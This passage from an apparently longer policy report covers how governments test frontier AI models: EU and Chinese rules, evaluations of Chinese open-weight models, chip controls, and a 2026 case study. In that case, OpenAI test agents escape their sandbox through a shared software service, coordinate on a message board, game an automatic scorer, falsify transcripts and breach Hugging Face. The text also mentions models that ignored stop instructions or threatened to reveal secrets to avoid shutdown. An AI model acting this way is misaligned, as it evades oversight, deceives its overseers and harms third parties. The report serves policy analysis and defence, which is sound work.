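The individual indicators could be more useful than a total, especially if officials measured them directly. A health ministry could send an urgent patch to a sample of hospitals and record how many days each took to install it. If the slowest quarter took more than four months, the ministry would know which hospitals to help before the next open-weight model caught up.

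## How do other governments test, and what can be done about models built abroad?

The European Union has gone further than the United States or Britain in making tests compulsory. Its AI Act requires developers to test their most capable general-purpose models, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate those models itself, restrict access to them and fine their developers. China also has binding rules, but they mostly cover services offered to the Chinese public. Neither system gives a government much control over a model once a foreign developer has published its parameters.

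### What the EU's AI Act requires

Under the EU's AI Act, the developer of any general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, tell companies that build the model into their products what it can and can't do, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning those that could cause widespread harm, must also evaluate them, have testers attack them to find weaknesses, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from hackers. Developers can't avoid these extra duties by publishing a model under an open licence, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

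Under the EU's AI Act, the developer arranges the tests. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, says the Act obliges developers of very capable models to use outside experts. A voluntary code of practice describes one way to comply, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed it. Developers don't have to wait for an official to approve each release, so the EU's law is closer to Anthropic's proposed framework than to the American AI Security Act.

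If the Commission suspects a problem, it first demands documents. If the answers are inadequate, its AI Office can evaluate the model, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In extreme cases, the Commission can "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", according to a Commission spokesman quoted in Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

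A developer with poor safeguards also risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher (cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*). For a company with revenue of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

### How far the Commission has used its powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. Some requests covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Others, sent to more than 30 companies, covered copyright and training data. Chinese companies were among those the Commission contacted.

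On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the incidents in which their models had escaped from tests, including how many there had been and which had happened in Europe. Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. Officials were still analysing the replies to the August requests. As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have evaluated a model itself, restricted one or fined a developer.

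The Commission may not have the power to act on the incidents. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, though not tests in real-world conditions. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reports that specialists therefore doubt the Act covers these incidents, while a Commission official argues that it can apply if an escaped model affects the EU market. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, says the Commission can evaluate models before release. If the specialists are right, the Act does not cover the stage at which several of the worst incidents of 2026 took place.

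Still, the EU has a published set of duties with known penalties, which the United States lacks. A developer can find out in advance what officials may ask for and what they may do if the answer is unsatisfactory. But the Commission has yet to show that it can examine a frontier model as well as UK AISI does, and so far it has relied on what companies tell it.

### China's approach

China regulates particular kinds of AI service. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) lists rules on generative AI, labels for AI-generated content, human-like chatbots and agents. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh led the November report for the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, with contributors from Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, Chinese research institutes and some foreign universities. The report describes itself as a scholarly assessment that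 represents no country's position.

China's main requirement before release comes from its 2023 interim measures on generative AI services. A company whose service could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment, or hire someone to do it, and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator. The measures forbid content that incites people to overthrow the state and also require steps against discrimination. They apply to services for the public in mainland China, so they do little for a foreign company that downloads a Chinese model and runs it on its own computers.

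Research institutes do much of the published testing for dangerous abilities. Zeng's institute, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, runs a set of tests called ForesightSafety Bench. Some of the models it tested exceeded their permissions or ignored instructions to stop.

Chinese frameworks address security and social harms together. An official framework from September 2026 covers risks in the technology itself, risks from its use, and wider effects on society. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh's report covers five areas: crime and misuse, false information, failures in critical systems, social and psychological effects, and catastrophe. It discusses both falling youth employment in South Korea and models that threatened to reveal secrets to avoid being shut down.

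The report then ranks risks by urgency and potential severity. Where harm could be both fast and irreversible, it recommends testing for dangerous abilities before deployment, setting thresholds in advance and postponing deployment if necessary. CAISI and UK AISI would agree with most of this, but these are recommendations, and Chinese law may not require them.

A broad approach makes it harder to neglect everyday harms, as Amos Toh complains the American system does. But it also lets a government present censorship as safety, and it doesn't ensure that developers guard against the dangers that worry foreign governments. American and British testers found that the safeguards on the Chinese model Kimi K3 didn't stop it from trying to hack, whatever checks it had passed in China.

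### Kimi K3, tested days before publication

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its parameters by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), so the June halt on CAISI's publications evidently had exceptions.

One of the tests, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, part of the Chrome browser, and measures how far it gets towards a working attack on each. Kimi K3 scored 32%, and GLM-5.2, previously the most capable open-weight model at cyber attacks, scored 24%. But Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, which the leading models reached on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

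Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on The Last Ones, UK AISI's simulated and undefended company network. GLM-5.2 averaged 11 steps, and the leading American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, which is consistent with a true success rate of about 2% to 40%.

These numbers may overstate how much the gap between Kimi K3 and the American models matters to an ordinary criminal. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, which are on in the public versions. Kimi K3 could be more useful to him, despite being weaker, if it helps with requests that the American models refuse.

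The same is true for defenders. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face couldn't use closed frontier models to examine the malicious code because of their safety restrictions. Its staff instead ran GLM-5.2 on their own servers, according to The Business Times' *随着美国在人工智能领域加大赌注，中国能否凭借开放权重模型赢得世界？* (2026).

Moonshot later published the parameters, according to *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* (TechInformed). Neither testing institute had the power to prevent this. By late November the company had also published the parameters of a newer model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (People's Daily, 2026) calls the largest open-source model in the world.

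### How far behind is DeepSeek?

CAISI's most detailed recent evaluation of a Chinese model concerns DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI (2026) tested it on nine benchmarks in five fields: cyber attacks, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then combined the results with a method from educational testing, which treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. If a model has ability *θ* and a task has difficulty *δ*, the model's chance of success is:

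*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*θ* − *δ*))

CAISI converts the abilities to a scale on which every 200 points triples the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, give or take 28, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The gap of 460 points multiplies the odds by:

3^(460 ÷ 200) ≈ 12.5

On a task where DeepSeek V4 Pro had a 50% chance of success, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. CAISI concluded that the Chinese model was about eight months behind the frontier. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, the model had scored level with American models that were only two months old.

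One objection to CAISI's private tests is that outsiders can't check them. However, CAISI took the useful precautions of choosing its benchmarks before seeing the results and reproducing one of DeepSeek's published scores to make sure it was running the model correctly.

A more serious problem is that a single figure for the delay hides large differences between tasks. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored 96% on one mathematics competition, but DeepSeek scored 32% to GPT-5.5's 71% on the cyber tasks, though CAISI estimated the 32% from only some of those tasks. UK AISI put the same model four to seven months behind on its own cyber tests, but cautioned that this didn't predict whether open-weight models would match the more recent jumps in ability.

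An Israeli security company, A Security, got a very different result in November when it had models look for flaws it had planted in web applications. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of them in every run, more than any of the five closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. The company used its own scaffold, and the article names no Anthropic model among those tested. An attacker looking for common website flaws may already not need an American model, though the result doesn't show that Chinese models are as good at the hardest attacks.

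Critics might also suspect CAISI of favouring American companies, since the commerce secretary told it to defend them against foreign regulation. But CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to use than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American equivalent, on five of the seven benchmarks where it compared them, which is some evidence against bias. Joint work with UK AISI also eases the suspicion somewhat, because promoting American industry is not the British institute's job.

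### What the evaluations could change

CAISI's earlier evaluation of DeepSeek, from 2025, found weaker security than in American models, as well as censorship. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* warned that both could pose risks to consumers, software developers and national security. In November 2025, CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. The findings are useful for different purposes:

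| Model evaluated | Main finding | What it could change |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek models, 2025 | Weaker security than American models; censored answers | Government purchasing and warnings to businesses |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, November 2025 | Most capable Chinese model at its release | Which model to test more closely |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About eight months behind, and cheap | Estimates of how long defenders have |
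| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Can sometimes take over a small, undefended network | Urgent repairs at weakly protected organisations |

Purchasing is the easiest of these to act on. CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, to support evaluations of models before agencies use them (NIST). An agency can refuse a model with poor security without having to prove that it would cause a disaster.

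Private companies are free to ignore such a decision, and many would have reason to. The Business Times reports that Chinese open-weight models consistently cost 60% to 90% less than closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI. On OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to different models, Chinese models rose from 1.2% of American companies' use in December 2024 to 58% in July 2026, though OpenRouter's customers may not be typical.

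A House report of 20 November found that American companies already use Chinese models widely and that much of this use is hard to track. House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compares this to the case of Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. Small rural carriers kept buying Huawei equipment after Congress warned them in 2012, because it was cheap and it worked. The report recommends finding out which models are running where and building an American alternative. This seems more promising than another warning, because companies can hardly replace models they don't know they are using.

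The US and Chinese governments describe Chinese open-weight models differently. The Straits Times' *As the US ups the stakes on AI* reports that President Xi Jinping has promised AI as an "international public good" and that China launched a World AI Cooperation Organization in July. The House report describes a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent. But an open-weight model gives its users some independence, because its developer can't switch off their copies. The suspension of Anthropic's models in June showed foreign customers that Washington could cut off their access to closed American models.

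A foreign government has even weaker legal powers. The European Commission could fine a Chinese developer that does business in Europe, or order it to withdraw a model from the EU market. Once people have downloaded copies of a model, a test result is useful mainly as a warning to those whose systems might be attacked.

### Sharing results between governments

UK AISI and CAISI belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government testing bodies formerly called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. China was not a founding member. The network mainly shares methods. It ran a joint exercise on testing agents in July 2025, and in February 2026 it published the points its members agreed on for running automated evaluations.

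Sharing full results is harder. A government that has used secret knowledge of nuclear weapons to test a model can't give the questions to an ally whose staff lack clearance. Developers' confidentiality terms can also stop testers from sharing what they learn. And of the 24 countries Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh assessed, only seven had fairly stable arrangements for sharing information about risks and cases across borders, or for holding joint exercises.

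Governments may not be able to compare a shared test result with their own. CAISI estimated DeepSeek V4 Pro's delay at eight months, and UK AISI estimated it at four to seven. Both estimates are reasonable, because CAISI measured five fields and UK AISI measured one. An official who saw only one estimate could easily misjudge how much time a hospital had to repair its systems.

Suppose the European Commission wanted to rely on a British test of a new model instead of repeating it. It would need to know:

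- which version of the model UK AISI tested, and whether its safeguards were on;
- which tools the model had, how much text it could process and how many attempts it made;
- how the testers scored cheating and runs that broke down;
- whether the developer allowed UK AISI to share the results.

The Commission could then rerun a small sample of the tasks. If its results were close to the British ones, it would have good reason to trust the rest. For a classified test, the institutes could agree beforehand on what a short conclusion means, such as "gives a trained chemist substantial help", and share only the conclusion. The Commission would understand the conclusion but would have to take more of the evidence behind it on trust.

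Governments can accept each other's findings without agreeing on how to respond. The European Commission, for example, could accept a British finding and restrict a model that the United States allowed. Developers would still benefit because they could go through one long evaluation instead of several. But a mistake by one institute would affect every government that relied on it, so it would be wise to keep some tests independent.

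### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. The White House expected the next meeting by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The two governments couldn't agree on a name for the dialogue. One official text calls it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the other calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (both quoted in ChinaTechNews.com, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

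US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)). According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, he planned to advance the dialogue in Shenzhen, where Trump met Xi later that month. Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Neither government appears to have published anything about how they would exchange testing practices.

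The two countries could share some practices without disclosing much. Both need to keep a model from escaping during a cyber test, and advice on sealing off a test network doesn't reveal how to attack one. Sharing incident reports could be even more valuable, because an accident like Claude Mythos 5's malicious package could just as easily reach Chinese computers. But a channel for these reports would help only if someone on the other end could act on a warning within the hour.

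Sharing the tests themselves is much less likely, because each government suspects the other of wanting to break into its networks.

### Chip export controls

A government that can't recall a foreign model can try to delay the next one. Training a frontier model takes large numbers of advanced chips, many of them designed by American companies, and the United States restricts their sale to China. Dario Amodei argues that democracies should keep their lead as large as possible to give themselves "breathing room" to slow down. Qian quotes this argument in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* and describes how common it is in Washington. A larger lead would leave more months between testers discovering a danger in an American model and the same danger appearing in a Chinese model that anyone can download. Amodei's company competes with Chinese developers, so it would also gain commercially.

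American policy on Chinese access to chips has been inconsistent. Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 advanced chips to Chinese buyers by May 2026, although none had shipped by then. On 16 November the department issued a rule to close a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres.

Early signs suggest that tighter controls slow Chinese developers. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites a report that Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, has delayed releases for lack of chips, and says China's lag of three to six months could grow to as many as nine. But American companies have also made it harder for others to copy their models by training on the models' answers, so the chip shortage may not explain all of the slowdown. DeepSeek is moving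 to Huawei chips, which could make the controls less effective over time.

Qian objects that nobody can say how large a lead would be enough. Evaluations have consistently put Chinese models behind for the past year, yet people in Washington keep describing China as catching up or about to win. If every lead seems too small, the United States will keep racing to extend it and never use the extra months for slower, more careful development. Governments could partly address this objection by committing in advance to specific uses of the time, such as a longer review of the most dangerous models or a deadline for repairing hospital networks.

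## How would testing and the other measures work together?

No single organisation has all the knowledge and authority needed to deal with a dangerous model. A whole-of-society approach would divide the work roughly like this:

| Who | What they know | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | How they built the model, and what their logs and internal tests show | Stop a run, improve safeguards, withdraw a hosted model |
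| Government testers | Secrets about attackers, and how rival models compare | Report findings and alert other agencies |
| Independent evaluators | Specialist methods, and whatever a developer lets them see | Check the developer's claims |
| Infrastructure operators | Which systems they run, and which they can't switch off | Install patches, disconnect equipment, rehearse recovery |
| Insurers | Claims from many organisations | Charge careless customers more, or refuse to cover them |
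| Courts | Whatever the parties can prove or a judge makes them hand over | Award damages and order changes |
| Researchers | New flaws and new ways to test | Publish, and repeat other people's tests |
| The press | What insiders and victims tell reporters | Publicise what companies and officials leave out |
| The public | What has happened to them | Complain, sue, vote, choose other products |

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that a body such as CAISI could pass evaluators' reports that AI models' cyber abilities are growing to the Department of Homeland Security, which knows how to protect sensitive information and prepare defences. The department would then have to get a usable warning to people who have never seen an AI evaluation.

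### One finding, from laboratory to hospital

Suppose a classified government test shows that a new model, with its safeguards off, can exploit an unknown flaw in a remote-access program that 400 hospitals use. Several people would have to act before a patient was any safer:

1. The testers tell the developer, which can strengthen the model's safeguards or delay its release. If the developer disagrees, the testers have no authority to insist.
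2. An official decides what to tell people outside the government. The test drew on secret knowledge of a criminal group, and the developer supplied the model in confidence. Hospital technicians don't have security clearances, so the warning goes no further unless somebody writes a version without the secrets.
3. The Treasury's clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, gives the flaw to the program's maker. Participation is voluntary, and a small maker may not have the money to write a patch quickly.
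4. The government tells hospitals to install the patch. Officials need no new powers to send this warning, but they can't make a private hospital act on it just by sending it.
5. Each hospital tests the patch and installs it, probably at night, on equipment that patients depend on. If the hospital can't pay for the extra work, the repair waits.
6. Insurers ask hospitals whether they have installed the patch. They can do this only if someone has told them that it matters.

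The clearance problem is the easiest to solve. A hospital only needs to know which program to update and how urgently, not which model found the flaw or which criminals might use it. Officials could send that information on the day of the test, even if they were still arguing with the developer about the model's release.

Money is harder, even though the sums may be modest. If the repair took 40 hours of a technician's time at each hospital, at $75 an hour, the total would be:

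400 × 40 × $75 = $1.2 million

The federal government could easily afford this, but 400 hospitals would have to pay for it from their own budgets, and some would have no technician to spare. It would help to make one official responsible for each serious finding until the hospitals confirmed they had installed the patch. No one has that job in the public descriptions of the August framework and Gold Eagle.

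### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models, with their cyber safeguards off, on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. OpenAI says an internal research model, which it had trained to be very persistent and never intended to release, was responsible for most of what followed. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

Each agent, a copy of a model with its own tools, was supposed to work alone and without internet access. The agents discovered they could leave messages for one another in a shared service that supplied them with software. From 8 July they used a flaw in that service to reach the internet, where they found passwords and other credentials that people had left exposed. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems.

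In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the message board and about 700 in the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions to steal, whereas Wijk and colleagues think they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked in order to fool it. Both accounts describe agents cheating on a test, with no human attacker involved.

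**Testing before release.** A release test would not have covered the main model, because OpenAI was never going to release it. Officials delayed the public launch of GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released on 9 July. By then, agents from its internal tests had already been on the internet for a day.

Testing the finished product might have given little warning anyway. After the breach, OpenAI found that the rate at which a model attacked the surrounding infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the public product's tools and instructions. A better-designed test could have helped more. No model had ever solved 198 of the tasks (22%), and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Removing them would have taken away much of the agents' reason to cheat.

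**Monitoring.** OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. In late May an internal team saw them using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call responders said there was no need to stop it. On 5 July OpenAI found that agents had taken over the software service. It rebuilt the service, blocked the flaws it knew about and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes such episodes as warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

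An alert needs to come with a rule for stopping the run. OpenAI says its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That may be true, but the responders in June also had an alert. California alleges that in September OpenAI detected another escape within minutes and that the run continued for two more hours. OpenAI has adopted a rule for serious alerts, under which staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

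**Incident reports.** California's SB 53 was in force but did not require a report of the hack. Jonathan Snow, of the governor's emergency services office, told a hearing in August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. LawAI, a legal research group, considers it far from clear whether the New York and Illinois laws would have required a report. OpenAI now wants California to strengthen its law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

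A duty to report near misses could have helped if the deadline had been short. Under a 72-hour rule, officials would have heard by 8 July about the takeover that OpenAI found on 5 July, three days before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Under California's 15-day rule, OpenAI could have waited until 20 July. Even a prompt report would have helped only if an official had questioned the decision to resume testing or warned companies that the agents might attack.

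Illinois won't require audits until 2028. An auditor visiting in June could have asked who had authority to stop a run and whether responders knew what the message board meant. But an annual audit could easily have come at the wrong time.

The inquiry by Wijk and colleagues took place after the damage was done, but it shows what outsiders can do with good access. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI limited them to seven questions and could redact any non-public information beyond the basic terms of the inquiry. They could not examine whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate or its planned repairs would work.

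METR, where two of the three investigators work, had called for broader independent investigations shortly before it agreed to these terms. Those investigations would also look for root causes, and METR said they could take weeks or months (The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*). A reader commenting on an online copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* wants investigators to have the legal power to compel access after serious incidents, like America's air-crash investigators. The inquiry's main weakness is that the company controls the questions, and such a law would remove that control.

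**Liability.** On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's unfair competition law. He wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified (CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

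The state is also asking for $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total only $400,000, though the court could count them differently. A court order to change how OpenAI tests its models would matter much more.

The investigation may already have produced useful information. California had subpoenaed OpenAI by early October (California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026)). California says in its complaint that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times, but had publicly reported only 27 such incidents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* cautions that the larger figure does not mean 80 successful attacks, and that no court has tested the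 allegations.

**The victim's own defences.** Hugging Face detected the intrusion with help from AI and cut off the agents' access on 13 July, a week before OpenAI realised its models might be responsible. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), AI also helped its staff analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. The company closed the flaws, replaced the stolen credentials and reported the attack to the police.

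Ordinary precautions might have limited the damage further. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends giving each program as few permissions as possible and using credentials that expire quickly. A small hospital might not have detected the intrusion, because it has neither Hugging Face's engineers nor the computers to run its own AI model.

The two companies also had different parts of the evidence. Hugging Face knew it had been attacked but not by whom. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. The companies made the connection three days later, when they found they were looking at the same stolen credentials.

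### Why several safeguards can fail together

Security engineers use the term defence in depth for putting several protections in an attacker's way, so that one can stop what another misses. Suppose there are three, each of which stops 80% of the attempts that reach it. If they fail independently, the share that gets through all three is:

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%

Now suppose that a weakness common to all three lets an attacker past the whole set in 5% of attempts. The protections work independently in the other 95%, so the total becomes:

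0.05 + 0.95 × 0.008 ≈ 5.8%

About seven times as many attempts now succeed, although each protection looks almost as good as before when tested alone. Adding a fourth protection of the same quality and with the same weakness would lower the success rate only to about 5.2%, while reducing the common weakness from 5% of attempts to 1% would lower it to about 1.8%. Fixing what the protections have in common therefore helps more than adding another one.

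OpenAI's test environment had this problem. On 9 July an agent broke out of its sandbox, the sealed-off computer meant to contain it, and tried to reach the internet. The network controls blocked it, but the agent then got around them through the shared software service, which OpenAI had left accessible because the agents needed it for their work.

Measures outside the developer can also share a weakness, most commonly reliance on what the developer chooses to disclose. Government testers examine the version the developer supplies, and auditors read the developer's documents. A state receives an incident report only if the developer notices the incident and decides that the law covers it. If the developer doesn't know what its agents are doing, or doesn't want to tell anyone, all three measures can miss the same problem.

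The investigation of the breach had a similar weakness. Wijk and colleagues relied on transcripts from OpenAI. There were too many for three people to read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to help analyse them. The agents had also found a way to falsify the record of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained some falsification. The investigators found only small-scale falsification, but they couldn't rule out having missed more.

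Other measures depend less on the developer. Hugging Face's logs recorded the attack without OpenAI's help. A court can compel a company to produce documents it would rather withhold, and an employee can report what managers have left out. A hospital that has repaired its software is safer whatever the developer does. If a government already has several measures that rely on the developer's account, it would probably do better to spend additional money on a measure that works without it.

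### An early-warning system modelled on bank supervision

Before the 2008 financial crisis, supervisors concentrated on whether each bank was sound and paid too little attention to risks that many banks shared. Later reforms, including the international rules known as Basel III, added protections for the financial system as a whole. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes a similar approach to the models that AI companies use internally. It would start as a voluntary pilot and could later become law.

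One layer of the system would handle warnings. Companies, outside researchers and government testers would report dangerous abilities, security breaches and signs of lost control to a government coordinator. The coordinator would judge how urgent each report was and pass it to one of four groups, covering cyber attacks, biological and chemical threats, loss of control, and theft or sabotage. Each group would have agreed beforehand how to respond. For the United States, Mehta suggests that the Commerce Department's export-control bureau could receive the reports and CAISI could assess them, though neither has the power to demand them.

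The other layer would set safety requirements, called buffers, using three measures. The first estimates how much damage a misbehaving model could do:

*Compute at risk* = *C* × *A* × *R*

*C* is the effective computing power used to train the model. *A* is the model's autonomy and *R* is its reach into other systems, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The second measure counts the hours experts have spent attacking the model, giving less weight to hours from testers who lack independence or access. For example, 100 hours by a fully independent team would count as 100 if the team could examine the model's parameters, but as 20 if it could only send the model questions. Mehta describes these access weights as placeholders. The third measure scores how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure.

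A model with a high risk or a poor safety score would need tighter isolation, more audits or slower deployment. The requirements would also tighten for everyone when models across the industry were improving unusually fast, as banks must hold more capital during a credit boom.

The comparison with banking is most useful for problems that several companies share. Models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all reached real systems during tests run by the same contractor, Irregular. A coordinator that learned of the first case could have told Irregular's other customers to check their internet connections, which no single developer could have done. The coordinator might also have linked OpenAI's July takeover to Hugging Face's intrusion sooner.

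The buffers are less convincing. A model with *C* = 100 and *A* = 0.9, in a sandbox that supposedly limits its reach to *R* = 0.01, scores 0.9. If the model secretly gets onto the internet and its reach rises to 0.5, the score should be 45, fifty times higher. OpenAI's research model was supposed to be in a sandbox, so the formula could have rated it as fairly safe until somebody noticed the escape. Mehta anticipates part of this problem by setting a minimum reach for very capable models and recalculating when their reach changes, but the coordinator can't recalculate until someone reports the change.

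Mehta acknowledges other differences. Auditors can check a bank's balance sheet, but nobody has an equivalent way to account for a model's abilities. Credit cycles last for years, whereas AI can change within weeks. In a banking crisis, a central bank can lend money to stop the panic, but no institution can undo the spread of a dangerous AI system. Bank capital also absorbs losses whatever their cause, while even a thousand hours of testing give no protection against a flaw the testers missed.

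Companies might also manipulate their scores, as banks have done with their own risk calculations, and a government could use the reports to spy on or punish a developer it disliked. Mehta proposes standard scoring rules, limits on how officials use the reports, and a requirement that legislators periodically renew the system. Mehta reports no experiment, so the proposal's value is still unproven. It seems better to start with the warning layer, which could begin without the formulas.

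### What should come first?

Hardly anyone wants only one measure, but governments have limited money, staff and legislative time. People who agree on most of the facts still disagree about what to do first, partly because they make different assumptions:

| Priority | About measurement | About speed | About trust in government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Tests can reveal serious abilities even if they can't prove safety | Testers can find dangers early enough for others to act | Expert agencies will use secret knowledge competently and report honestly |
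| Binding duties | Officials can check what companies do, even where they can't measure the danger | Well-written duties will stay useful as models change | Legislators, regulators and courts will treat companies fairly |
| Resilience | Defenders don't need a precise measure of each model | Defenders can prepare before dangerous abilities spread | Agencies can spend money well and coordinate repairs |
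| Slower development | Current tests are too weak to justify continuing at full speed | Abilities are growing faster than tests, laws and repairs | Governments can enforce a slowdown fairly and verify that rivals comply |

People who put testing first can argue that every other measure needs its results. Without knowing what models can do, legislators can't set sensible thresholds and hospitals can't tell which repairs are urgent. Testing also costs far less than replacing equipment in thousands of hospitals. The July breach strengthens the case for testing models earlier, in properly sealed environments, rather than relying on tests tied to release.

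Those who want binding duties first can reply that OpenAI had enough information to act in June. Its staff had traced the suspicious activity to a particular test but let it continue. A legal duty to pause would have addressed that decision without requiring anyone to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. Bonta and a bipartisan group of other attorneys general urged Congress in September to regulate large models immediately. The practical weakness of this position is that Congress has passed no such law, and a duty that politicians write badly or enforce selectively could last for years.

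Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, have argued for both resilience and broad access to AI. In a passage quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), they say the future will be safer if power is widely distributed and more people can help build defences. They compare this to making cars safer through better roads, seat belts and traffic laws, where the "goal wasn't to stop people from driving".

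Hugging Face's response supports the argument for resilience, because the company ended the attack without knowing where it came from. The comparison with cars also supports binding duties, since traffic laws are compulsory, but it applies less well to a model that breaks into another company before its release. Broad access also gives attackers better tools, so it helps only if defenders can use those tools faster than attackers can.

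Supporters of slower development can point out that the other three approaches all need time for testers to build harder tests, legislators to write rules and hospitals to install patches. A company can stop a particular line of work quickly, as OpenAI did on 25 July when it halted all training and use of the research model behind the breach and of models derived from it. Stopping a whole industry would be much harder, because each company and each country would need confidence that its competitors had stopped too. If only American developers slowed down, Chinese models could reach the same abilities as American ones after a shorter gap, and defenders might gain little.

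These priorities conflict most clearly when money is short. With an extra $50 million a year, Congress could raise CAISI's regular allocation from $10 million to $60 million, or pay for 250 engineers at $200,000 each to work in hospitals and water utilities. People who expect testers to find the next serious danger in time would be inclined to choose CAISI, while those who expect testers to miss it, or hospitals to be unable to act on the warning, would hire the engineers.
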